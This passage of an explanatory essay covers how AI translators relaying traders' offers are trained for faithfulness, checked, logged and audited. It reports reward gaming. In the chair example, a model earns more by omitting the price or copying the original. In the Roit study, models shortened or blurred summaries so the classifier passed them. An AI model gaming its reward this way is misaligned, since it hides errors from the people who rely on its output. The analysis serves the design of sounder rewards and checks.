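3. The training program calculates a reward from p and subtracts a penalty if the model has drifted from the way it wrote before this training.
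4. The program adjusts the model to make high-scoring summaries more likely, and the cycle starts again.

In simplified form, the reward was (1 − α) × log p − α × drift. The logarithm makes a confident rejection lower the reward sharply, since log p is about −0.01 when p is 99% and −4.6 when p is 1%. α sets how strongly the drift penalty holds the model to its old style. The method needs no human-written summaries at this stage, so the unreliable BBC sentences no longer serve as the target. Roit and colleagues had people rate two versions of the large model, which differed in both α and temperature, the randomness of word choices.

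| How the 11-billion-parameter model was trained | Passed by the classifier | Fully supported, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| On all the examples | 63.9% | 27.3% |
| On checked examples only | 74.5% | 31.3% |
| With the reward, α = 0.2, temperature 0.3 | 83.2% | 39.0% |
| With the reward, α = 0.1, temperature 1 | 94.7% | 56.6% |

The best version doubled the share of summaries that people found fully supported, but the classifier judged its summaries supported far more often than people did. The raters were strict, because they were told to answer "no" for any slight deviation, but the errors they found still matter. By majority vote, they judged 39 of the best model's 100 summaries unfaithful, and 28 of those contained small additions, mostly names, numbers, places and job titles that weren't in the article. One summary called a man an ambassador when the article never mentioned his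 job. He had been one, and the classifier may have accepted such additions because it had learned similar facts in its own training.

That result is worrying for traders because training can't remove an error that the classifier doesn't detect, and an invented number is among the most expensive errors in business.

### Newer methods

Much of the work in 2026 concerns answering questions from a given text, as an inbox assistant does when a buyer asks how much the chairs cost. Several methods now score each step of the model's reasoning as well as its answer. *GRACE* added such a score when training its small Qwen3 model, and the model became more faithful. Its accuracy on the benchmark's two parts also rose, from 53.5 to 56.0 and from 39.1 to 40.1. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved as well. Faithfulness was judged by two AI models, one of which was also from the Qwen family,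 but the ratings from the other, Google's Gemma, agreed.

Two groups independently published methods called FaithRL in February 2026. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) penalise unsupported steps but give credit for sound partial work. Their models made up less and answered at least as accurately. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* tested the other method only on small models and warns that larger models may find different ways to exploit a reward.

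An AI relaying a message sometimes has to pass on a statement that contradicts what it learned in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) has an AI evaluator judge whether the source supports each answer, and uses that judgement as a reward. This training, done on unrelated questions, also improved a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's results on FaithEval-Counterfactual, a test whose passages contradict well-known facts. A model rewarded only for correct answers was slightly more accurate on average. But a seller whose chairs are unusually cheap should prefer the model trained to follow the source, so that it relays the price as the email states it.

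### How a model could exploit a reward for the chair offer

Suppose a developer wants to reward faithful translations of the Lisbon offer. The offer has four terms: the chairs, the quantity, the price and the reservation about stock. A simple reward would be

**score = K − 2U − 10C**

where K is the number of terms kept, U is the number of unsupported additions, and C is the number of changed numbers, lost negations and dropped conditions.

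| What the buyer receives | K | U | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chairs at €21, subject to stock | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| The same, with "free delivery" added | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1,000 chairs at €20, subject to stock | 3 | 0 | 1 | −7 |
| 1,000 chairs at €21 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −7 |
| 1,000 chairs, subject to stock | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| The Portuguese original | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The last two rows show the loopholes. A model can get full marks by copying the Portuguese, which is faithful but useless to a buyer who can't read it. It can also leave out the price and lose only one point. If the chance of getting the price wrong is q, stating it scores 4 − 11q on average, while omitting it always scores 3, so the model does better by omitting the price whenever q is above about 9%. Raising the penalty for an error from 10 to 100 lowers that threshold to about 1%, so a harsher penalty leads the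 model to leave out more information.

Roit and colleagues saw the same thing. Their smallest model, with 220 million parameters, cut its summaries to half the length of the BBC sentences, since a shorter summary contains less that could be wrong. The researchers also examined 60 summaries at the points in training where the classifier's label changed, usually from unfaithful to faithful. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced a specific description with a broader one. For instance, in a summary about two astronauts, "landed in Florida" became "returned to Earth". In another, about the arrest of two people, the model dropped the phrase "on suspicion of manslaughter".

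Vagueness can be acceptable in a one-sentence news summary. People thought 78% of the best model's summaries captured the main point, compared with about 62% under ordinary training. But if a translator were just as vague and turned "delivery by 10 May" into "delivery in spring", the buyer could lose a customer.

The penalty for drifting is the usual way to discourage a model from suddenly writing very short texts or copying whole paragraphs, and it mostly worked in the larger models. The best model took more of its words from the article, 75% instead of 69%, but it didn't start copying long passages. However, when Roit and colleagues tried different settings, the classifier passed fewer summaries from models with a stronger penalty (a higher α), and also fewer from models with a lower temperature. The version with α = 0.2 had both, so the stronger penalty probably explains only part of its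 worse results with human raters.

Another defence is to combine rewards that have different weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* combines the evaluator's judgement with a reward for matching known correct answers, and puts both on the same scale so that neither dominates. In the chairs example, a developer could require the output to be in English, which closes the copying loophole, and count a missing price as a changed one, so that omitting it scores −7. But then guessing a price the model can't read would never score worse than leaving it out.

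### Asking the sender

A better reward would give the model a third choice, which is to mark the price plainly as unclear or ask the seller about it. Suppose this scores 3. The model should then state the price if its chance of error is below one in eleven, and ask if it is higher. If the developer raises the penalty to 100, the model should ask whenever that chance is above 1%. A harsher penalty then leads to more questions rather than more vagueness, which is what a seller with €1,000 at stake would want.

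*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) uses a reward that distinguishes between correct answers, wrong answers and "I don't know". Each question comes with two passages, one of which contains enough information to answer it. If the passage lacks that information, the model earns a reward for "I don't know" and a penalty for answering. If the passage has it, a correct answer scores highest, but a wrong answer scores higher than "I don't know".

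That order makes sense for discouraging a model from giving up on questions it could answer, but it is wrong for relaying a price, because a wrong answer can cost the seller €1,000 while a question takes a minute of somebody's time. The paper also tests a version that penalises a wrong answer and "I don't know" equally when the passage is sufficient, but a relay should go further and rank the wrong answer last. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident one.

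Too many questions would also cause trouble. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions may teach them to approve everything automatically. A more basic limit is that a model can ask only about something it registers as doubtful. Training can teach it to ask about a smudged figure on a scanned order or an ambiguous Turkish pronoun, but helps much less with the translator that wrongly writes €20 with complete confidence.

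### What OpenAI tells its models about other people's words

The October 2025 *Model Spec* has a rule that comes close to a duty of faithful relay. When a user asks a model to transform a text, for example by translating it, the model should change only what the user asked it to change. In a chat, it may point out that the text seems to need a correction. If a program will use the output directly, and the developer has asked for "just the translation", the model should translate without comment.

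OpenAI illustrates this with a user who asks for labels to be added to a function that contains a bug. In both settings the model should leave the bug alone, but in a chat it should also mention it. By the same reasoning, if the seller of the chairs mistypes €21 as €2, the model should translate "€2" and tell the seller that the figure looks odd. An email program that translates automatically would faithfully send "€2" without warning anyone, whereas a good human interpreter would have asked about the figure.

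Some of OpenAI's other guidance can conflict with its rule against unrequested changes. A model that is unsure of a number should use words such as "about", which makes sense when it gives the population of Paraguay but would be harmful if it relayed an offer of chairs at "about €21". OpenAI gives this guidance less authority than the rule against changes, so the model should relay the exact price. But the advice to leave out uncertain details that aren't essential has the same authority as that rule. OpenAI presumably meant this advice for the model's own factual claims, and could resolve the conflict by adding a sentence that limits it to those.

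For agents, OpenAI adds that a model should check with the user before a high-stakes action if the user may have made a mistake, such as forgetting a "not". It treats sending an email as an action with side effects, and it requires the user and the agent to agree on limits in advance, which could include a minimum price.

The no-change rule is least useful for summaries, because it gives conditions and deadlines no special protection. When a model makes a significant error, OpenAI wants it to acknowledge the error immediately and correct course or ask for guidance. The user is the obvious person to tell, but a buyer who has already received the wrong price also needs to know before booking a lorry.

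### Honesty towards the other side

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that when Claude translates for someone, that person is its "principal", meaning someone whose instructions it gives weight to, and the other party is not. Claude should still care about the other party's wellbeing, and in a negotiation it should be honest and considerate towards them without representing their interests. The passage doesn't specify how closely a translation must follow the original, and its example doesn't fit a service that both traders have switched on.

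The two companies differ on lying to third parties. Suppose the seller tells its agent to write, falsely, that another buyer has offered €23. Anthropic wants Claude to "basically never" lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, which would include the buyer. OpenAI's default also protects third parties, but the user can override it with an explicit instruction. OpenAI's separate rules against helping with illegal conduct might still stop the email. A buyer can't see what instructions the seller's agent has received, so Anthropic's rule is more useful to the buyer.

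Anthropic's honesty rules cover only what Claude sincerely asserts as its own view. If the seller writes that veneered chairs are solid oak and Claude translates the sentence, the claim is the seller's, and Claude's rules on avoiding harm govern whether it should help. This seems right when everybody knows the text is a translation. It is less clear when Claude paraphrases, because Claude picks the words, or when the buyer has no idea that a machine is involved. Anthropic exempts statements that both sides know aren't the speaker's own view, but this buyer doesn't know that anyone other than the seller is speaking.

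Writing €20 by mistake is not lying, so honesty rules hardly address the most common problem. Claude should also avoid overstating its confidence in its own beliefs, but that doesn't cover the seller's "may", which expresses the seller's uncertainty. A short rule requiring a model to preserve the sender's numbers, conditions and degree of certainty would cover both cases.

Models also don't always follow their developers' published aims. OpenAI tested its models against the whole *Model Spec* and found that GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Those rates cover everything from tone to safety, so the rate for translations could be much higher or lower. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section to the document called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A trader suing over a changed price could cite the no-change rule as evidence of what OpenAI considers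 proper. OpenAI could reply that it had stated in the 2025 version that its models did not yet fully reflect the document.

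## How can a garbled message be caught, recorded and proved?

A wrong price is easiest to fix before the buyer reads it. Training doesn't remove every error, so a relay also needs to check each message before delivering it. If the check misses an error, the traders need records that show where €21 became €20.

### Comparing the two texts

The simplest check is a program, with no AI, that lists the numbers, dates and names in each version and raises an alert if the lists differ. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, tested a check of this kind for numbers and units by planting 5,332 errors, such as a service interval of 300 hours instead of 30, in farm machinery manuals in 24 languages. The program caught every planted error in numbers and units and raised alerts on only 0.8% of the unaltered text.

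But it also flagged 38% of harmless rewrites, including every one that changed a thousands separator. A seller in Lisbon may write "1.000" where an English reader expects "1,000", so a crude check would flag the quantity in a correct translation. Names are harder to check, partly because their spelling can change between languages. In *REBEAL* (2026), simple rules for picking out name errors among translation mistakes were right only 15% to 26% of the time.

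Languages express negations and conditions in too many ways for a simple list to cover. Oksanen therefore trained a small language model to read the English and the translation together and report any difference. It caught 98% of lost negations and 97% of dropped conditions, but it was weak on numbers. It usually flagged a number ten times too large but caught only 4% to 55% of those ten times too small, depending on the training run. It never flagged an error when a torque's unit changed from newton metres (Nm) to newtons (N). A business should run both checks, since the number comparison covers the model's worst gaps.

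The model did much worse on genuine text. Oksanen examined 20 of its alerts on real Finnish translations and found that 19 were false, because Finnish expresses obligations and negations differently from English. Even a fairly accurate checker will raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a translator garbles one offer in 500, so that 10,000 offers contain 20 errors. A checker that catches 90% of them finds 18. If it also wrongly flags 3% of the good offers, it raises about 300 false alarms, and only about one alert in 18 is real.

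People soon ignore or disable a system that gives too many false alarms. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) mentions a pilot who thought pilots would probably switch off an automatic ground-avoidance system after a single false manoeuvre. One remedy is to sort differences by their consequences. In air traffic control, *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) treats "two-fifty" for 250 knots as a harmless difference in format, but a 1,000-foot altitude error as critical. A translator for traders could likewise ignore differences in separators but hold back any offer in which the price differs.

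### Translating back

A sender who can't read a translation can check it by having a program translate it back. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tried this with 65 English-speaking doctors, who had to decide whether to give patients Chinese translations of their discharge instructions. Of the doctors who saw a back-translation, 94% rejected a translation that garbled the instructions for two antibiotics, compared with 53% of those who saw an automatic quality rating. But the doctors with back-translations were worse than the others at recognising good translations, and only 31% of them rejected a faulty warning about painkillers.

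The main danger in checking a translation by translating it back is that the second translation repairs the first one's error. One of Oksanen's manuals said "Used oil must be collected and disposed of", and a planted error weakened "must" to "should" in the Estonian. A model trained on the manufacturer's own manuals translated it back as "must", so an English reader would have seen nothing wrong. The table shows how many planted errors each method exposed.

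| Planted error | Back-translation by the untrained model | Back-translation after training on the manuals | Trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 97% | 93% | 85% |
| Changed unit | 100% | 88% | 62% |
| Opposite word, such as "on" for "off" | 70% | 60% | 93% |
| "Must" weakened | 94% | 30% | 96% |
| Lost negation | 85% | 66% | 98% |

Training raised the back-translations' scores on standard quality measures but also made them hide more errors. The model had learned the usual content of manuals and wrote that. A furniture seller who trained a translator on old contracts could have the same problem, because the program might restore usual terms in the back-translation that the English version had lost.

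### Asking both texts the same questions

A question-and-answer comparison catches a lost condition only if one of the questions covers it. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) has a language model list the facts in the source before it writes the questions, which makes a question about "subject to stock" more likely. The sender then sees the answers from the source beside those from a back-translation. Ki and colleagues thought a good back-translation system was unlikely to hide errors, but Oksanen's results cast doubt on this for a specialised system.

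In *Should I Share this Translation?*, the same researchers (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) compared this aid with three others. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether translated COVID-19 guidance was safe to give to a neighbour. Half of the 20 translations were safe, so guessing would have been right half the time.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Correct decisions that they changed to wrong ones |
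|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 65% | 10% |
| An AI's written explanation | 69% | 13% |
| A back-translation | 72% | 7% |
| Questions with both answers | 77% | 8% |

The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best aid, people were wrong nearly a quarter of the time, and they generally found bad translations harder to judge than good ones. *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) found that people who saw back-translations while writing in a language they didn't know became more confident, but their translations were no better.

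A preview should therefore show the seller the few terms that matter, not just a whole email to approve. Before the offer goes out, the Lisbon seller could see a one-line Portuguese summary of the English text: "1,000 chairs, €20 each, no conditions". Most people would notice the two mistakes in that summary.

The buyer has less chance of spotting them. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025), evaluators found about 98% of errors without seeing the source, but the ones they missed included a dropped word and a "steep" ridge that became "incredible". Both errors left sentences that read naturally.

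### Reading it back

Pilots and hospitals use a spoken version of the telegraph's repeated message. An air traffic controller gives an instruction, the pilot reads it back, and the controller listens for mistakes. In 48 hours of American recordings, Cardosi, Brett and Han (1996), in *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, found that about 1% of read-backs contained an error and that 40% of those errors went unnoticed or uncorrected. Cardosi (1994), in *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, found 19 wrong read-backs, of which controllers missed seven. Four of the 19 confused the left and right runways of the same number, a slip about as small as €20 for €21.

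Read-back takes little time. In *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004) had staff at three health care organisations ask the people they phoned with urgent laboratory results to repeat them back. This exposed 29 errors in 822 calls and took 12.8 seconds a call, or about six minutes for each error caught. But busy people sometimes skip it. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* reports that trauma teams confirmed 73.5% of spoken orders for medication and only 61.9% of those for blood.

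Software can help listen for read-back errors. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) reports that an automatic system detected 81% of them in real recordings. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 91% accuracy with a newer method, but on partly artificial conversations, which may be easier.

Under American aviation rules, the controller is responsible for catching a pilot's wrong read-back, as AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes* explains. A similar rule would suit traders. If a buyer replies "Confirming 1,000 chairs at €20", the seller has a clear chance to object, and little excuse later for having said nothing. But if the reply goes through the same translator, "€20" could come back as "€21", so the traders should exchange the main terms as plain figures that no program rewrites.

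### Why a second AI may miss the same error

Many developers use one AI model to judge another's output. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%, but if they miss the same errors, they still miss 10%.

Real AI judges fall somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge tends to pass a wrong answer that it would have given itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that this is a particular risk when the judge and writer come from the same model family. Choosing a different kind of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models and models built to choose between fixed answers made many of the same mistakes.

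Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap among ten judges. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated judges are worth is

**n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

where r is the average correlation. For these judges that is 10 ÷ 2.89, or about 3.5. A provider who reports that ten AI judges approved a translation therefore has much weaker evidence than it seems.

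Running the same judge several times helps even less. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, tested how well models detect serious errors in German translations, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With a tuned prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.96 on a set of largely artificial errors but only 0.41 on a 2021 set with subtler ones. A majority vote over three runs raised these scores to 0.97 and 0.42. Current models should do better than GPT-4o, which is old, but the gap between the two sets is a reason to distrust any provider that tests its checker only on artificial errors.

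Comparing numbers is useful here because this check fails in different ways from a language model. Hossain and colleagues also recommend measuring the judges' shared mistakes on a small set of examples with trusted answers. For a translator of offers, those examples should include many conditions and unusual prices.

### What the record should contain

When an error gets through, the traders need to reconstruct what happened. Each part of the record settles a different point in the chair dispute.

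| Record | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| The Portuguese and English texts, as sent and as displayed | Whether the price changed, and at which step |
| The instructions to the program | Whether it had permission to shorten or soften the message |
| The program's version and settings, and who switched it on | Whose tool it was, and whether an expert can repeat the test |
| The time of each step | Whether the buyer booked transport before the seller corrected the price |
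| Any preview, alert or confirmation | Who had a chance to notice the error |

Payment companies have begun to sign records of this kind. Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes a version with three mandates. An agent creates an "intent mandate" when its user asks for an item. A "cart mandate" then records approval of the final basket, and a "payment mandate" shows the payment network that an AI agent placed the order. Each carries a cryptographic signature, so any later change can be detected. The protocol now has two mandates, one for checkout and one for payment, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*.

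A signature shows what the user approved, but the agent may have written the text. AP2's documentation therefore overstates the value of the signed record when it presents it as proof of the user's intent that directly addresses the risk of agent error. If a user asks for five apples, the agent records 500 and the user taps "approve" without looking, the signed record becomes strong evidence against the user. A better record would also include the user's original words.

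AP2 covers purchases, so it wouldn't help a seller whose offer was garbled. But the Lisbon seller could sign the line of plain figures it might attach under a UETA security procedure. Adding "subject to stock" to that line in a fixed format would also let the buyer's software catch a missing condition.

### Logging duties and privacy

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and the companies that provide or use them must generally keep those logs for at least six months. The high-risk list covers fields such as recruitment, credit scoring and asylum, but not ordinary sales. Even in those fields, preparatory tasks can be exempt from the high-risk rules, and the act's preamble gives translating initial documents as an example. The act would almost certainly not require the chair seller's translator to log anything.

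The act's logs also might not settle a dispute about wording. They are meant to help companies trace risks and monitor the system, which doesn't always require a copy of every message. Six months is also a short time to keep them, since a trader in England can usually bring a contract claim up to six years after the breach.

European data protection law lets companies hold only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it, so keeping every message for six years could break the law. A store of private business correspondence would also attract thieves. The provider could instead record only the time, the program's version and a hash of each text, which is a short code calculated from the text. Changing €21 to €20 produces a completely different hash. The traders would keep the texts, and if they later disagreed, the hash would show which copy is genuine.

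Someone who knew the rest of a short message could discover the price by trying every likely one until the fingerprint matched, so the program should mix in a random value that only the traders hold. A fingerprint also can't restore a text that both traders have deleted.

### If the log is missing

Emery presumed carelessness from an unexplained error in Ayer's case, where everybody knew that the word "ten" had disappeared from the telegram. If a court presumed carelessness from a missing log, the AI provider and its customer might still disagree about whether the program had changed anything. A seller who regretted offering chairs at €20 could edit its own copy to €21 and blame the translator.

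The seller should therefore have to prove the change before the presumption applies, for instance by comparing the original on its email server with the buyer's copy. The provider could then respond with evidence that it had tested the program properly and compared the prices before delivery. If the provider had promised to keep a log but failed to, a court could go further and accept the seller's account of the change, unless other evidence contradicted it.

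Current law gives less help than this. American federal judges can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them. A provider that never kept logs would normally escape this presumption. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets courts presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, but the directive doesn't cover the chair traders' losses.

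With a complete log, an expert can run the same version of the model on the same text 1,000 times, though the log won't show why the model wrote €20. If €20 appears only twice, the error was a rare accident, but if it appears 400 times, ordinary testing should have caught it. The test works only if the provider has kept the old version of the model, which is as important as keeping the log.

### How many messages should an auditor read?

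A provider that wants to show it was careful needs to know its error rate. Suppose an auditor picks 3,000 translated messages at random, compares each with its original and finds no material error. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding none would be 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or just under 5%. The auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of n messages contains no material errors, the auditor can say with the same confidence that the rate is below 3 ÷ n. If the auditor finds one error, supporting the 1 in 1,000 claim takes a sample of about 4,740.

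This assumes that the auditor notices every error. An auditor who catches 80% of errors can claim only that the rate is below 1 in 800. Careful reading is also slow. At six minutes a message, roughly the time professional translators spent on short passages in the Russian study, 3,000 messages would take 300 hours.

A random sample can easily miss a serious weakness in an uncommon kind of message. Suppose that one message in 100 contains a condition such as "subject to stock", and the translator drops one condition in 20. Only one message in 2,000 is wrong, and a random sample of 3,000 has a 22% chance of containing no errors. Yet a trader who depends on such conditions would still lose one in 20 of them. A test of 60 messages that each contained a condition would reveal the fault about 95% of the time.

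The size of the loss matters too. An error that sends €1 million to the wrong account once in 100,000 messages costs an average of €10 per message, far more than the chair seller's €2. An auditor sampling at random would need about 300,000 messages without such an error to rule out that error rate, so the auditor should test account numbers separately.

Auditors can also check real messages that seem risky. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked 3,000 English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, partly by how unfamiliar the source text was. The 20% ranked riskiest contained 71% of the major errors. Adding back-translation to the ranking raised that figure only to 72.5%. A sample chosen this way exaggerates how common errors are, so a provider also needs a random sample to estimate the error rate.

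The provider has the easiest access to real messages but also the most to gain from a flattering audit. An independent laboratory could test the translator with invented offers, without reading anyone's correspondence, but it would have to keep the offers secret and change them often. It would need customers' consent to take a random sample of real messages, and large exporters might agree because they stand to lose the most. Insurers could pay for audits, since they need an error rate to set a premium. A shopping site or bank that can block AI agents could require a clean audit before letting them in.

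An audit covers only the version tested. A provider that updates its translator every month should at least repeat the targeted tests with each update, which takes little work because the messages and correct answers already exist.
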